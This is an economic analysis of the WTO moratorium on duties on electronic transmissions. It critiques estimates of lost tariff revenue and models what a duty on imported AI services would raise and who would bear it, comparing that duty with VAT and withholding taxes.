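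Banga also wrote that two vaccine doses for everyone in the least developed countries would have cost about 4 billion dollars, while a duty could have raised 7.7 billion there between 2017 and 2020. The 7.7 billion figure uses bound rates. At applied rates, her table gives 1.8 billion, including the duty on goods that still arrived physically.

### Did the moratorium save governments money?

Lee-Makiyama and Gopalakrishnan, who work with the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, argue that governments gained revenue from the moratorium. A duty raises prices, so people buy less, firms earn less and the government collects less from its other taxes. They estimated that India would lose 51 times as much in other taxes as it collected in duty.

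The economists used a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations for what households, firms and governments buy from one another. When a user changes one thing, such as a duty, the model calculates new prices, output and trade. The economists chose six online activities, including software, data hosting, online retail and advertising. Their data did not separate these from other services, so they simulated small duties, mostly below 1 percent, on four broad sectors. They then estimated the tax revenue lost through lower profits, consumption and employment.

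In the model's first run, one country charged the duty alone, and India lost 716 million dollars of output and 584 million dollars of taxes. In the second, all other countries charged the same duty in return. The table shows the second run, in millions of dollars a year.

| Country | Lost taxes | Lost output | Expected duty, UNCTAD 2019 | Expected duty, UNCTAD 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,007 | 1,930 | 497 | 39 |
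| China | 244 | 606 | 492 | 81 |
| Indonesia | 23 | 164 | 54 | 1 |
| South Africa | 12 | 25 | 36 | 1 |

The claim that India would lose 51 times as much in other taxes as it would collect in duty comes from dividing $2,007 million by $39 million. The $39 million is from an earlier and much smaller UNCTAD estimate, in *Rising Product Digitalisation and Losing Trade Competitiveness* (2017). With the 2019 estimate, the ratio for India falls to four, and Indonesia, South Africa and China would collect more in duty than they lost in other taxes. The economists report these gains but say the cost of collecting the duty would turn them into losses. They did not estimate that cost.

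The two figures in each ratio assume different duties. The lost taxes come from a duty on a wide range of services, including cloud computing and advertising, while the expected revenue comes from a duty on the films, books, software and similar goods on UNCTAD's lists. A government that charged the wider duty would also collect revenue from it, but the economists left that revenue out.

The result for India is also hard to believe. In the model, India loses more in taxes than in output, although its governments collect a little under a fifth of GDP in tax. If taxes fell in proportion to output, the tax loss would be about 350 million dollars, less than the 497 million in duty that UNCTAD projected in 2019. India would still be worse off, because the model puts the lost output at 1.9 billion dollars, but its treasury would gain revenue overall.

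Two further assumptions push the losses up. The economists assumed that buyers would not switch from foreign to domestic services. They argue that foreign suppliers are hard to replace in the short run, and that a duty would raise nothing if buyers switched at once. That is plausible for specialised software, but less so for advertising or retail. The assumption also excludes the benefit that India and South Africa wanted, which was more customers for local companies. The economists also fixed the real wages of unskilled workers, so when demand falls, people lose their jobs instead of accepting lower pay. In the model, India loses almost 1.3 million jobs if other countries retaliate.

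Banga criticised the study for these reasons and others. The retail sector in the model's data includes hotels and car repairs, and the business sector includes real estate, none of which are electronic transmissions. The model also assumes perfect competition, although a few very large companies dominate digital markets. She argued that a duty would increase local production and encourage foreign companies to invest in the country to avoid it. Duties can have this effect, as they did with phones in India, but she did not estimate its size, and the higher prices would still hurt firms that use the services.

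Members of the Global Services Coalition, a group of service-industry associations, gave financial support to the ECIPE study. The companies they represent would have had to pay the duties or pass them on to customers. That is a reason to read the study carefully, but its method has weaknesses regardless of who funded it. The other estimates also come from bodies with their own positions. UNCTAD and the South Centre work on behalf of developing countries, and most OECD members wanted the moratorium to continue.

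The ECIPE study's basic economics is sound, although its ratio isn't. Governments would collect less than the formula suggests, because buyers would respond to higher prices and some local firms would have higher costs. Public Citizen replies that most of the recent growth in internet traffic comes from streaming, social media and games, which businesses don't use as inputs. But traffic is a poor measure of value, because video uses far more data than accounting software. Andrenelli and López González found that, on average, only about 44 percent of digital services imports by value go to final users, and the rest are inputs for businesses.

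Public Citizen also argues that if the revenue is as small as the moratorium's supporters claim, governments will not bother to charge the duty, so a ban is unnecessary. This is a good argument against a permanent moratorium, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that developing countries lost billions, because governments lost nothing if they would not have charged the duty.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

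Nobody appears to have published a new worldwide estimate in 2025 or 2026. Third World Network was still quoting UNCTAD's 10 billion dollars a year when the Yaoundé conference opened in March 2026. The most recent large figure for those years is Banga's 2022 forecast that, from 2025, the annual loss at bound rates would reach at least 25 billion dollars in developing countries and 5.3 billion in the least developed countries. She again applied the rates to physical and online imports together and assumed that the growth of 1998 to 2010 would continue.

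The World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026), by the tax lawyer Edwin Vanderbruggen, uses Cambodia as an example. Cambodia's digital imports grew from 333 million dollars in 2017 to 568 million in 2023. Vanderbruggen judges that the duty Cambodia gave up was modest at best, but he does not calculate it. Banga had estimated Cambodia's loss for 2020 at 42 million dollars at bound rates and 22 million at applied rates.

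By Vanderbruggen's figures, Cambodia's digital imports grew by about 9 percent a year, close to the growth rate Banga assumed for the world. But the figures cover digital services as well as products once sold as physical goods, so they do not confirm Banga's estimate.

### Why none of this measures AI

The usual method would put the revenue lost on AI services at zero. It measures how far imports of a physical product have fallen below their past trend, and AI services such as chatbots were never imported as physical products. Banga wrote in her 2019 critique of the ECIPE study that UNCTAD's estimate included only products that already had a customs code and nothing entirely new.

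The data also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. UNCTAD's trade figures end in 2017, Banga's update ends in 2020, and the OECD economists used figures from 2021 or earlier. Banga's forecast for 2025 dates from June of that year, but it does not account for AI because it only extends an old trend in books, discs and similar goods.

The ECIPE study comes closest, because it includes software and data hosting. But its trade data are from 2011, scaled up to 2017, and it groups these services with much else.

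Andrenelli and López González treat cloud computing and similar services as "born digital" and exclude them from their estimate of lost duties. They count these services only as a source of VAT, which they think would make up for the lost duties in 77 of 106 countries. These services, which include AI, are the part of trade that grew fastest.

The amounts could be much larger for services than for digitizable goods. Banga's 2022 paper puts cross-border (Mode 1) imports of services at 705 billion dollars in 2017, compared with about 80 billion for digitizable products. Only some of those services are delivered online, and hardly any were AI in 2017. To estimate what a duty on AI could raise, economists would need to know how much each country pays foreign AI suppliers, and neither customs records nor the usual services statistics show that separately.

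## What would a duty on AI services raise, and who would pay it?

In a large developing country, a 10 percent duty on AI services would raise between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars a year, a small sum compared with its national budget. Buyers inside the country would probably pay most of the duty. At that rate, the country as a whole would gain as long as foreign suppliers absorbed at least a small share.

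### How much do countries buy from foreign AI companies?

Governments do not publish figures for what a duty on AI services would raise, so an estimate has to start from the suppliers' sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about 50 billion dollars in early December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (2026). Anthropic's had reached about 80 billion by the end of October, up from 9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. The two companies' combined revenue is therefore about 130 billion dollars a year.

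The total leaves out Google, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and AI built into other software. The omission is small among mobile apps. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that consumers spent 301 million dollars on ChatGPT in April 2026 and 138 million on five rivals, including 76 million on Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accounted for about 86 percent of this spending. The omission is probably larger in cloud computing and office software, where Google and Microsoft bundle AI with other products.

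Much of the 130 billion dollars comes from Americans, whose purchases foreign duties could not cover. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). US users accounted for nearly 40 percent of the ChatGPT app's revenue up to 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *Appfigures* (2025). If both shares still held and applied to all sales, customers outside the United States would spend about 57 billion dollars a year with Anthropic and OpenAI. A 10 percent duty in every other country would then raise at most 5.7 billion dollars, and rich countries would collect much of it.

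For a single country, the answer depends on whether its share of spending resembles its share of use. In India, the two differ widely. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) puts India's share of Claude use in 2025 at 7.2 percent, second to the United States. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reports that India had nearly 20 percent of generative AI app downloads that year but only about 1 percent of spending inside the apps. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) puts the shares at 16 percent of downloads and just under 1 percent of spending.

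Indonesia's and Nigeria's shares of use are calculated from Anthropic's index, which compares each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. The index is 0.27 for India, 0.36 for Indonesia and 0.2 for Nigeria. Indonesia has about a fifth as many working-age people as India, and Nigeria about an eighth. The low estimates below assume that spending lags use in Indonesia and Nigeria by as much as it does in India's app stores.

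| Country | Share of Claude use | Imports if spending matches use | Imports if spending lags use | 10 percent duty, if purchases hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.2 percent | 9.4 billion dollars | 1.3 billion dollars | 130–940 million dollars |
| Indonesia | About 1.9 percent | 2.5 billion dollars | 0.3 billion dollars | 30–250 million dollars |
| Nigeria | About 0.7 percent | 0.9 billion dollars | 0.1 billion dollars | 10–90 million dollars |

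The high estimates are almost certainly overstated, because many people in poorer countries use free versions or cheap plans. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI's head there called turning them into paying subscribers a challenge, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

The low estimates are probably too low, because app stores don't record most business purchases. Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions. Indian businesses have good reason to pay by usage, because software tasks made up 45.2 percent of Indian use of Claude in November 2025, the largest share of any country, according to Anthropic. Business Standard (2026) reports that Indians spent just over 1 billion dollars on all in-app purchases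 in 2025, so even the low estimate for India assumes that businesses do most of the buying.

### From imports to revenue

Suppose a country imports 2 billion dollars of AI services a year, which is near the top of the range for Indonesia and near the bottom for India. A 10 percent duty would raise 200 million dollars if nobody bought less and suppliers kept their pre-duty prices the same.

Some people will buy less. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If suppliers add the whole duty to the price, the revenue is:

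duty raised = rate × imports before the duty × (1 + rate)^elasticity

With an elasticity of −1.5, a 10 percent duty cuts purchases to 1.1^−1.5, or about 87 percent, of what they were. Imports fall from 2 billion dollars to 1.73 billion, and the duty raises 173 million. A 25 percent duty would raise about 358 million, compared with 500 million if purchases stayed the same.

The elasticity of −1.5 is an assumption, and no published study appears to measure it for AI in a developing country. With −0.5 the 10 percent duty would raise 191 million dollars, and with −3 it would raise 150 million. Businesses that already rely on AI would probably cut their use only a little after a 10 percent price rise, because AI saves so much time. Anthropic estimates that Indian users take about 15 minutes to finish tasks that would take them 3.8 hours without AI. Households deciding whether to pay for a first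 subscription would respond more to the price.

Indonesia has budgeted for about 3,150 trillion rupiah (roughly $177 billion) of revenue in 2026. The duty's $173 million would be about 0.1 percent of that, and less than half of what Indonesia's VAT on foreign digital products has raised in an average year since 2020.

Singh, who wants developing countries to keep the right to tax AI at the border, objects to this kind of calculation because AI companies are still establishing themselves. He argues that today's sales are therefore a poor guide to the value that will later cross borders, and he cites a UN estimate that the world market for AI will reach 4.8 trillion dollars by 2033. That market includes much more than services sold across borders, but he is right that the revenue could grow quickly. If Indonesia's imports rose tenfold, to 20 billion dollars, the same duty would raise about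 1 percent of today's budget.

Growth in use may not increase duty revenue, however, because a duty is a percentage of the price. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If competition makes AI much cheaper, a country could use far more of it and still collect little duty.

### A supplier without rivals

Suppliers could pay the 173 million dollars out of their profits, or buyers could pay it through higher prices. Suppose a foreign company sells an AI service that nobody else can match, and serving another customer costs it nothing. At a monthly price of p dollars, people in the country buy q = 60 − p subscriptions.

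At a price of p dollars, the company earns p × (60 − p), which is highest when p is 30. It then sells 30 subscriptions and earns 900 dollars. The 30 buyers value the service at 30 to almost 60 dollars each, so on average they pay 15 dollars less than it is worth to them, a total gain of 450 dollars.

Now the government charges a duty of 20 dollars per subscription. The company keeps p − 20 from each sale and earns (p − 20) × (60 − p), which is highest at a price of 40. It sells 20 subscriptions and keeps 400 dollars, 500 less than before. The buyers' gain falls by 250 dollars to 200, and the treasury collects 400. The country is therefore 150 dollars better off, even though its residents pay a higher price for AI.

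The company raises its price by only half the duty because it would lose too many customers with a larger increase. At 50 dollars, it would sell 10 subscriptions and keep 30 dollars on each, for a total of 300 dollars, less than the 400 it earns at 40. In this example, a duty of 20 dollars is best for the country. A duty of 30 would bring the treasury 450 dollars, but buyers would lose more than the treasury gained.

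Homi Katrak set out this result in *Multi-National Monopolies and Commercial Policy* (1977), and James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed it in *Tariffs and the Extraction of Foreign Monopoly Rents under Potential Entry* (1981). It gives the best economic case for a duty on AI, because the duty lets the government take part of a foreign company's rent without access to its accounts.

### Suppliers that compete

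Suppose instead that several foreign companies sell equally good services, and that each subscription costs them 30 dollars to provide. Competition holds the price at 30 dollars. People again buy 30 subscriptions and gain 450 dollars. An official who saw only the price and the number of sales could not tell this market from the monopolist's.

Here the duty instead raises the price by the full 20 dollars, because no company can sell below 50 dollars without making a loss. People buy only 10 subscriptions and their gain falls to 50 dollars.

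| | One supplier, no running costs | Competing suppliers, cost of 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 → 40 dollars | 30 → 50 dollars |
| Subscriptions sold | 30 → 20 | 30 → 10 |
| Buyers | −250 dollars | −400 dollars |
| Treasury | +400 dollars | +200 dollars |
| The country as a whole | +150 dollars | −200 dollars |
| Foreign suppliers | −500 dollars | 0 |

The competing suppliers lose nothing because they were earning no rent. Local buyers pay the 200 dollars that the treasury collects, and they lose another 200 because some of them go without a service that was worth more to them than it cost.

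Brander and Spencer also examined what happens when a local company could enter the market. Suppose one could offer the same service at a cost of 25 dollars. The foreign monopolist then charges 25 to keep it out, sells 35 subscriptions and earns 875 dollars. When the government imposes the duty of 20, the monopolist absorbs all of it, because the local company pays no duty and would take its customers if it raised its price. The treasury collects 700 dollars, and buyers still pay 25 per subscription.

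In the monopoly example, the company absorbs half the duty because the example assumes that demand follows a straight line. If the elasticity of demand is instead the same at every price, a monopolist's most profitable price is a fixed multiple of its costs. A percentage duty does not change that multiple, so the buyer pays the full 10 percent on top. Residents of the country that imposes the duty may therefore pay it even when the company is highly profitable.

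### How much must suppliers absorb?

The share of the duty that suppliers absorb hardly changes the revenue, but it determines whether the country gains. The next table uses the earlier example of 2 billion dollars of imports, a 10 percent duty and an elasticity of −1.5.

| Share of the duty that buyers pay | Price rise for buyers | Duty raised | Buyers' loss | Effect on the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
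| None | 0 | 182 million dollars | 0 | +182 million dollars |
| Half | 5 percent | 177 million dollars | 96 million dollars | +81 million dollars |
| All | 10 percent | 173 million dollars | 186 million dollars | −13 million dollars |

The first row shows 182 million dollars rather than 200 million because suppliers have to cut their pre-duty price to keep the buyer's bill unchanged. On a bill of 100 dollars, the supplier gets 90.91 dollars and the treasury gets 9.09.

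With these numbers, the country gains if suppliers absorb more than about 7 percent of the duty, so the argument for a duty is hard to dismiss even if buyers pay most of it. But the calculation leaves out collection costs and US retaliation, and it values a dollar in the treasury the same as a dollar kept by buyers. Indonesia sells roughly 30 billion dollars of goods to the United States each year, so an extra US tariff of one percentage point would come to about 300 million dollars a year.

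When buyers pay the whole duty, they lose slightly more than the government collects. *Electronic transmissions and international trade* (Andrenelli and López-González, 2019), an earlier paper by the OECD economists, found a similar ratio for digitizable goods. In its simulation, removing the tariffs on these goods made consumers 940 million dollars better off, 73 million more than governments lost in revenue. The tariffs had therefore cost buyers about 1.08 dollars for each dollar of revenue.

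The loss beyond the revenue grows much faster than the duty rate. If buyers paid the whole duty, the loss would be about 64 million dollars at a 25 percent rate, five times as large as at 10 percent.

### Do AI companies look like the monopolist?

Judging by their overall profits, the companies seem to have little rent to tax. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50 percent to 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was about 10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter, the only profitable quarter among the results it had disclosed by October. It lost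 567 million in the third, when it also booked about 2 billion dollars of charges for matching donations.

For a small country, though, the relevant measure is the margin over the cost of serving customers there, not overall profit. The companies would pay for training, staff and future capacity even if they sold nothing in Indonesia. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter. On a 100-dollar sale, that leaves 44 dollars, and absorbing a 10 percent duty would use up about 9 of them.

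Anthropic could therefore afford to absorb the duty, but it might not. Its margin may also be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic blamed a lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A company that buys capacity in a hurry has more customers than it can easily serve, so it has little reason to accept $91 from a buyer in Jakarta if a buyer in Tokyo will pay $100 for the same computing. During a shortage, even a supplier with high margins behaves much like the competing suppliers in the model.

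Competition is also growing. ChatGPT's app earned 18.5 times as much as its leading rivals combined in January 2025, and just over twice as much in April 2026. Business customers switch too. For example, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Price cuts are consistent with growing competition, but they are weak evidence alone, because a monopolist would also cut its price if its costs fell.

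Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, push prices further towards cost. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, release such models, and many independent companies sell access to them. These companies cannot charge much more than their computing costs because competitors can offer the same model. They therefore earn little rent, and a duty on their services would fall almost entirely on buyers.

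Open weights have another effect if somebody runs the model inside the country, where its answers aren't subject to customs duties. The local host then acts as Brander and Spencer's potential entrant. If Anthropic added 10 percent to its price in Indonesia, customers for whom an open model is good enough would move to the local host, so Anthropic might absorb some of the duty to keep them. This works only where local companies have enough computing power, so it is more plausible in India than in Malawi. The effect is also weakest for the most difficult work, because customers who need the best model have no close substitute.

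### Do suppliers set a price for each country?

A supplier that charges the same price everywhere will not absorb one country's duty, because it would have to cut its price worldwide. Anthropic sells usage at dollar list prices. According to Sacra, its Sonnet 5.5 model costs 2 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) the customer sends and 10 dollars per million the model returns. Its Fable 5.1 model costs five times as much. If Anthropic offered a much lower price in one country, developers elsewhere would try to buy there.

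A duty on consumer subscriptions would raise little from each subscriber in India. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Go plan there in August 2025 at less than 5 dollars a month, then made it free for a year to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). A 10 percent duty would raise less than 50 cents a month on the paid plan and nothing while the plan is free. OpenAI would probably absorb part of the duty, because it already sets its price by what Indians will pay and would find it hard to add 10 percent.

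Most AI revenue comes from usage-based sales to businesses, where a single world price is more likely. At Anthropic, about 11,900 large customers accounted for 74 percent of revenue in the year to September 2026. A duty would therefore mainly raise costs for companies that use AI. Some of them are exporters, such as India's software companies, which have to match prices abroad.

### How other digital companies responded to taxes

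Digital services taxes are the closest test of who would pay a duty on AI services, because they mostly fall on foreign companies with considerable market power. Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 3 percent in France in 2019 and by 2 percent in Britain in 2020, matching the rate of each new tax. In November 2020, Google began adding 2 percent to the bill for ads shown in Britain and 5 percent in Austria, also matching the tax. In Turkey, where the tax was 7.5 percent, it added 5 percent.

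The Amazon case suggests that Amazon, which has considerable power over its sellers, passed on the full tax. The Google case is harder to interpret because Google sells most ads by auction, and an advertiser who expects to pay 2 percent extra can bid about 2 percent less. Google may therefore have borne some of the tax even where it added the full rate to the invoice.

Evidence from ordinary tariffs also suggests that buyers would pay most of a duty on AI services. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019) that US buyers paid almost the entire cost of the 2018 US duties. Andrenelli and López-González conclude that domestic consumers, not foreign firms, bear most of the burden of tariffs. Their conclusion concerns tariffs in general and may not hold for the best AI models, which have fewer competing suppliers than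 most taxed goods. Still, if foreign sellers rarely cut their prices to keep customers in the United States, they are unlikely to do so for a much smaller market.

Buyers would probably pay nearly all of a duty on business use and perhaps half to three-quarters of one on consumer plans. The consumer estimate is a guess, because no government has tried such a duty. If these estimates are right, a 10 percent duty would have a small overall effect on the country, which could be a gain or a loss. It would mostly be a tax on local companies that use AI, with foreign suppliers paying a modest share.

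This could change if one company pulled far ahead and customers had no substitute for its model. The monopoly example would then describe AI much better, and a country that had kept the right to charge a duty could gain by charging one. Chip makers and cloud companies might by then be taking part of the profit, and they would share the loss from the duty only if the AI company could bargain down their prices.

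### Suppliers that leave

Amon and Krummenacher warn that digital companies might leave countries that charge duties, which would hurt consumers. In the monopoly example, the supplier earns 900 dollars before the duty and 400 after it. If operating in the country costs 500 dollars a year for legal advice, local payments and customer support, the duty would turn the supplier's profit into a loss, and it would leave. The treasury would then collect nothing, and buyers would lose their entire 450-dollar gain.

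The duty alone would rarely drive out an AI company with a 44 percent margin. In a small country where the company sells 5 million dollars of services a year, its margin is 2.2 million dollars, and absorbing the duty would cost it about 450,000. It could also pass the duty on and keep selling to customers who would pay the higher price. In a small market, new paperwork is more likely than the duty to drive a supplier out, because appointing a local agent and filing monthly reports costs about the same in Uruguay as in India.

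Companies have withdrawn services over other kinds of charge:

- Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 after a law required such services to pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 under new rules.
- Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 to avoid similar payments.
- Spotify announced in November 2023 that it would leave Uruguay because of a copyright law that could have raised its costs. It changed its mind a month later, after the government assured it that it would not have to bear them.

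Google and Meta each dropped one feature that earned them little directly, and stayed in the country. None of the large platforms left France, Britain or India over a digital services tax. Spotify's threat to leave is the most relevant to a small developing country, because the company got what it wanted without leaving. The government of a country with a few million potential subscribers would have reason to fear a similar threat from an AI company.

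### Buyers and sellers that avoid the duty

Some buyers would avoid the duty without giving up the service. A multinational could buy subscriptions through its head office abroad and let its Indonesian staff use them. A freelancer could pay with a foreign card. Sellers could also include AI at no extra charge in a product with a lower duty, such as online storage.

Sales through cloud companies could also reduce the revenue from a duty. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙 2026) reports that Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If a cloud company's local subsidiary imported the service at the price minus that fee, it would pay 84 dollars for what a customer buys for 100, and a 10 percent duty would raise 8.40 dollars instead of 10. A subsidiary that bought from its own parent could declare an even lower price, unless customs officers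 successfully challenged it.

Running the model inside the country would avoid far more duty. OpenAI has arranged to use data centres in India run by HyperVault, part of the Indian company TCS, starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt. Indian customers can also use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, which processes their requests in India. These plans shrink what India could tax at the border, though they have nothing to do with avoiding a duty, since India doesn't charge one. Indonesia and Nigeria have smaller markets and less to offer companies choosing where to build, so more of their AI would continue to come from abroad and could be subject to a duty.

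## Which other taxes can reach foreign AI firms?

Governments can tax foreign AI companies in several ways besides a customs duty, and the moratorium never blocked any of them. Many countries already charge VAT on subscriptions from abroad, but businesses reclaim it. Withholding taxes could cover business purchases, although tax treaties often rule them out. Most digital services taxes do not apply to AI subscriptions.

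### VAT on imported services

To charge VAT on a foreign service, a country has to treat the sale as taking place where the customer is. Some older VAT laws tax services where the supplier does the work, so a subscription sold from California escapes the tax. The country also has to decide who sends the VAT to the government. The IMF working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Under the reverse charge, a registered business declares the VAT on its own purchase. For sales to households, the foreign seller registers and collects the VAT, as Indonesia's appointed sellers do.

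More than 60 countries make foreign sellers register in this way. The Tax Foundation (2024), a US think tank that favours broad consumption taxes, counted 101 countries that charge VAT or GST on cross-border online sales. EU revenue from these measures rose sevenfold between 2015 and 2022.

Indonesia's collections have also grown every year, from 0.73 trillion rupiah in 2020 to 5.51 trillion in 2022 and 10.32 trillion (roughly 580 million dollars) in 2025, according to MUC's *DGT's Digital Tax Revenue Reaches IDR52.85 Trillion Through May 2026* (2026). These totals cover all foreign digital products and do not show how much came from AI.

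By May 2026 Indonesia had appointed 271 companies to collect VAT on electronic commerce, and 233 of them were paying it in, according to DDTC News (2026). Two AI companies, Kling AI and PLAUD, joined the list that month, as Zatnika (2026) reports in *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*. This method suits AI because a few suppliers make most of the sales.

VAT is also the tax least likely to cause a trade dispute. Indonesia's agreement with the United States forbids digital taxes that discriminate against US companies. Its finance ministry said in February 2026 that VAT would continue because it applies equally to companies from all countries, according to VOI's *The Ministry of Finance Emphasizes that the PMSE VAT to US Companies* (2026).

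### Where VAT and a duty differ

If households in a country buy all their AI from abroad, a 10 percent VAT has the same effect on those purchases as a 10 percent duty, because there are no local AI suppliers for the VAT to cover. Either tax raises the price of a 100-dollar subscription to 110 dollars if the supplier passes it on in full, and the treasury collects 10 dollars. The supplier also has the same reasons to absorb part of either tax, so VAT takes as much of its rent on household sales as a duty would.

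A business can deduct the VAT it pays on AI from the VAT it collects on its own sales. Suppose the Jakarta design firm pays 100 dollars for AI and sells a design to an Indonesian household for 300 dollars, both before a 10 percent VAT. The firm pays 10 dollars of tax on the AI, charges the household 30 dollars of tax on the design, and sends the tax office the 20-dollar difference. The treasury ends up with 30 dollars, as it would if the firm had used no AI.

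If the firm sells the design to a customer in Singapore, the treasury collects nothing, because countries generally charge no VAT on exports and refund the tax on inputs. A 10 percent duty would raise 10 dollars and add the same amount to the firm's costs, whoever bought the design.

VAT therefore takes almost none of the rent that foreign suppliers earn from businesses, which probably account for most AI spending. The exceptions are buyers that cannot reclaim VAT, among which Hebous and colleagues list schools, public bodies, financial institutions and businesses too small to register. For a bank that uses AI to answer customers, VAT can be a cost, just as a duty would be.

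Unlike VAT, a customs duty taxes the AI that businesses use and gives local AI companies an advantage. A government that wants neither effect can do as well with VAT. It could set a higher VAT rate on AI than on other services to take more of the rent on household sales, as long as local suppliers had to charge the higher rate too.

### At the border or behind it?

In *Fiscal Revenue Mobilization and Digitally Traded Products*, the IMF economists Hanappi, Jakubik and Ruta (2023) used Banga's method to estimate how much trade in films, books, music, games and software had moved online. They calculated that VAT could raise up to about 2.5 times as much revenue from this trade as tariffs at current rates.

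Much of that gap comes from rich countries, which import a lot and have low tariffs. In upper-middle-income countries the two taxes would raise roughly the same amount, and in lower-middle-income countries VAT would raise more. Low-income countries would get little from either, because they import few digital products. The headline figure therefore overstates the revenue argument for VAT in some of the countries that objected to the moratorium.

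The estimates are upper limits, since they assume fast growth in online trade and perfect collection. The growth rate hardly affects the comparison, because both taxes apply to the same imports.

Hanappi and colleagues also prefer VAT to customs duties because it distorts buying and production less, builds on existing tax offices, and does not require catching transmissions at the border. They think the moratorium helped by committing governments to VAT.

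Governments can charge both duty and VAT, as they did on imported film discs, so a country that already charges VAT on streaming could add a duty and collect more. But it could also collect more by raising the VAT rate, without adding to its own businesses' costs.

A more serious objection is that weak tax offices find customs duties easier to run than VAT. A few officers at a port can check most of what enters the country, while VAT requires registered sellers, regular returns and refunds. Hanappi and colleagues accept that VAT will reach its potential only if developing countries invest in their tax systems, and want international support for this.

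A chatbot subscription does not pass through a port, so to charge duty on it, customs officers would need a seller willing to register or a bank that reports payments, as the tax office does for VAT. They would also have to classify the product and determine its origin.

Hanappi and colleagues cite a finding by Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz that half of the ten developing economies most dependent on tariffs are outside the WTO. The moratorium never bound these five, yet they charge no duty on electronic transmissions.

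### Withholding tax on AI bills

Withholding tax is strongest on business purchases, where VAT is weakest, because a business that pays a foreign supplier is easy to find and cannot reclaim the tax it withholds. Paraguay charges withholding tax on digital services used in the country. Business buyers withhold it from their own payments, and financial intermediaries such as card companies withhold it from households' payments. Uruguay similarly taxes internet video through financial intermediaries.

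Tax treaties are the main obstacle to taxing foreign AI firms' income, because they usually exempt the business profits of a supplier with no office in the country. They often allow a reduced withholding tax on royalties, and some also allow one on payments for technical services. But a customer who pays for software is usually seen as buying the use of a copy, not a right in the copyright, so the payment is not a royalty. A chatbot subscription is even less like a royalty, because the customer never receives a copy.

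Some governments have responded by widening the definition of a royalty. Malaysia now includes payments for images and sounds sent electronically. The UN, which publishes a model treaty that developing countries use in negotiations, has gone further and added several provisions on services:

| Provision in the UN model | What it covers | Would it cover an AI subscription? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12A (2017) | Managerial, technical and consultancy services | Only for a business, and only if the AI's work counts as one of these |
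| Article 12B (2021) | Automated digital services, including cloud computing | Probably, for businesses and households |
| Article 12, amended (2025) | Royalties, now including payments to use software | Possibly, if a subscription counts as using software |
| Article 12AA (2025) | Fees for cross-border services in general | Yes |

Articles 12B and 12AA take effect only when countries negotiate them into their own treaties. According to Hebous and colleagues, no treaty in force contains either article.

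Article 12B also lets a company choose to be taxed on its profit instead of paying the 3 or 4 percent of revenue that the UN suggests, an option that matters for AI. The company multiplies its local revenue by its worldwide profit margin and pays the country's ordinary tax on 30 percent of the result. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), an analysis from a tax research centre, describes this formula.

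A company with 100 million dollars of sales in Indonesia and a 20 percent margin would owe 1.32 million dollars at Indonesia's 22 percent corporate tax rate. If it were taxed on revenue, it would owe 3 to 4 million. A company with a loss as large as OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026 would owe no tax on profit.

The poorest countries have the most freedom to tax foreign AI firms because they have signed few tax treaties. By ICTD's count, these treaties cover 76 percent of services imports in lower-middle-income countries but only 11 percent in low-income ones. India and Indonesia have tax treaties with the United States, while Nigeria does not.

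Who bears a withholding tax depends partly on the supplier's home country. If that country lets the supplier subtract the foreign tax from its tax bill there, the home treasury bears the cost and the supplier has no reason to raise its price. But ICTD notes that most major exporting countries do not allow this for services supplied remotely unless a treaty requires it. A loss-making AI company would also owe little tax at home to subtract it from. Suppliers would therefore often try to pass the tax on to customers, for example through contracts that guarantee the supplier the full price.

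Forecasts of Article 12AA's effects differ sharply. A study by Oxford Economics for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated that losses from lower trade, investment and growth could cancel out the revenue from the tax. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for higher taxes on multinationals, replied that the study overstated those losses and understated the revenue the tax would protect. Hebous and colleagues point out that both sides are forecasting, since nobody has yet observed the tax in use.

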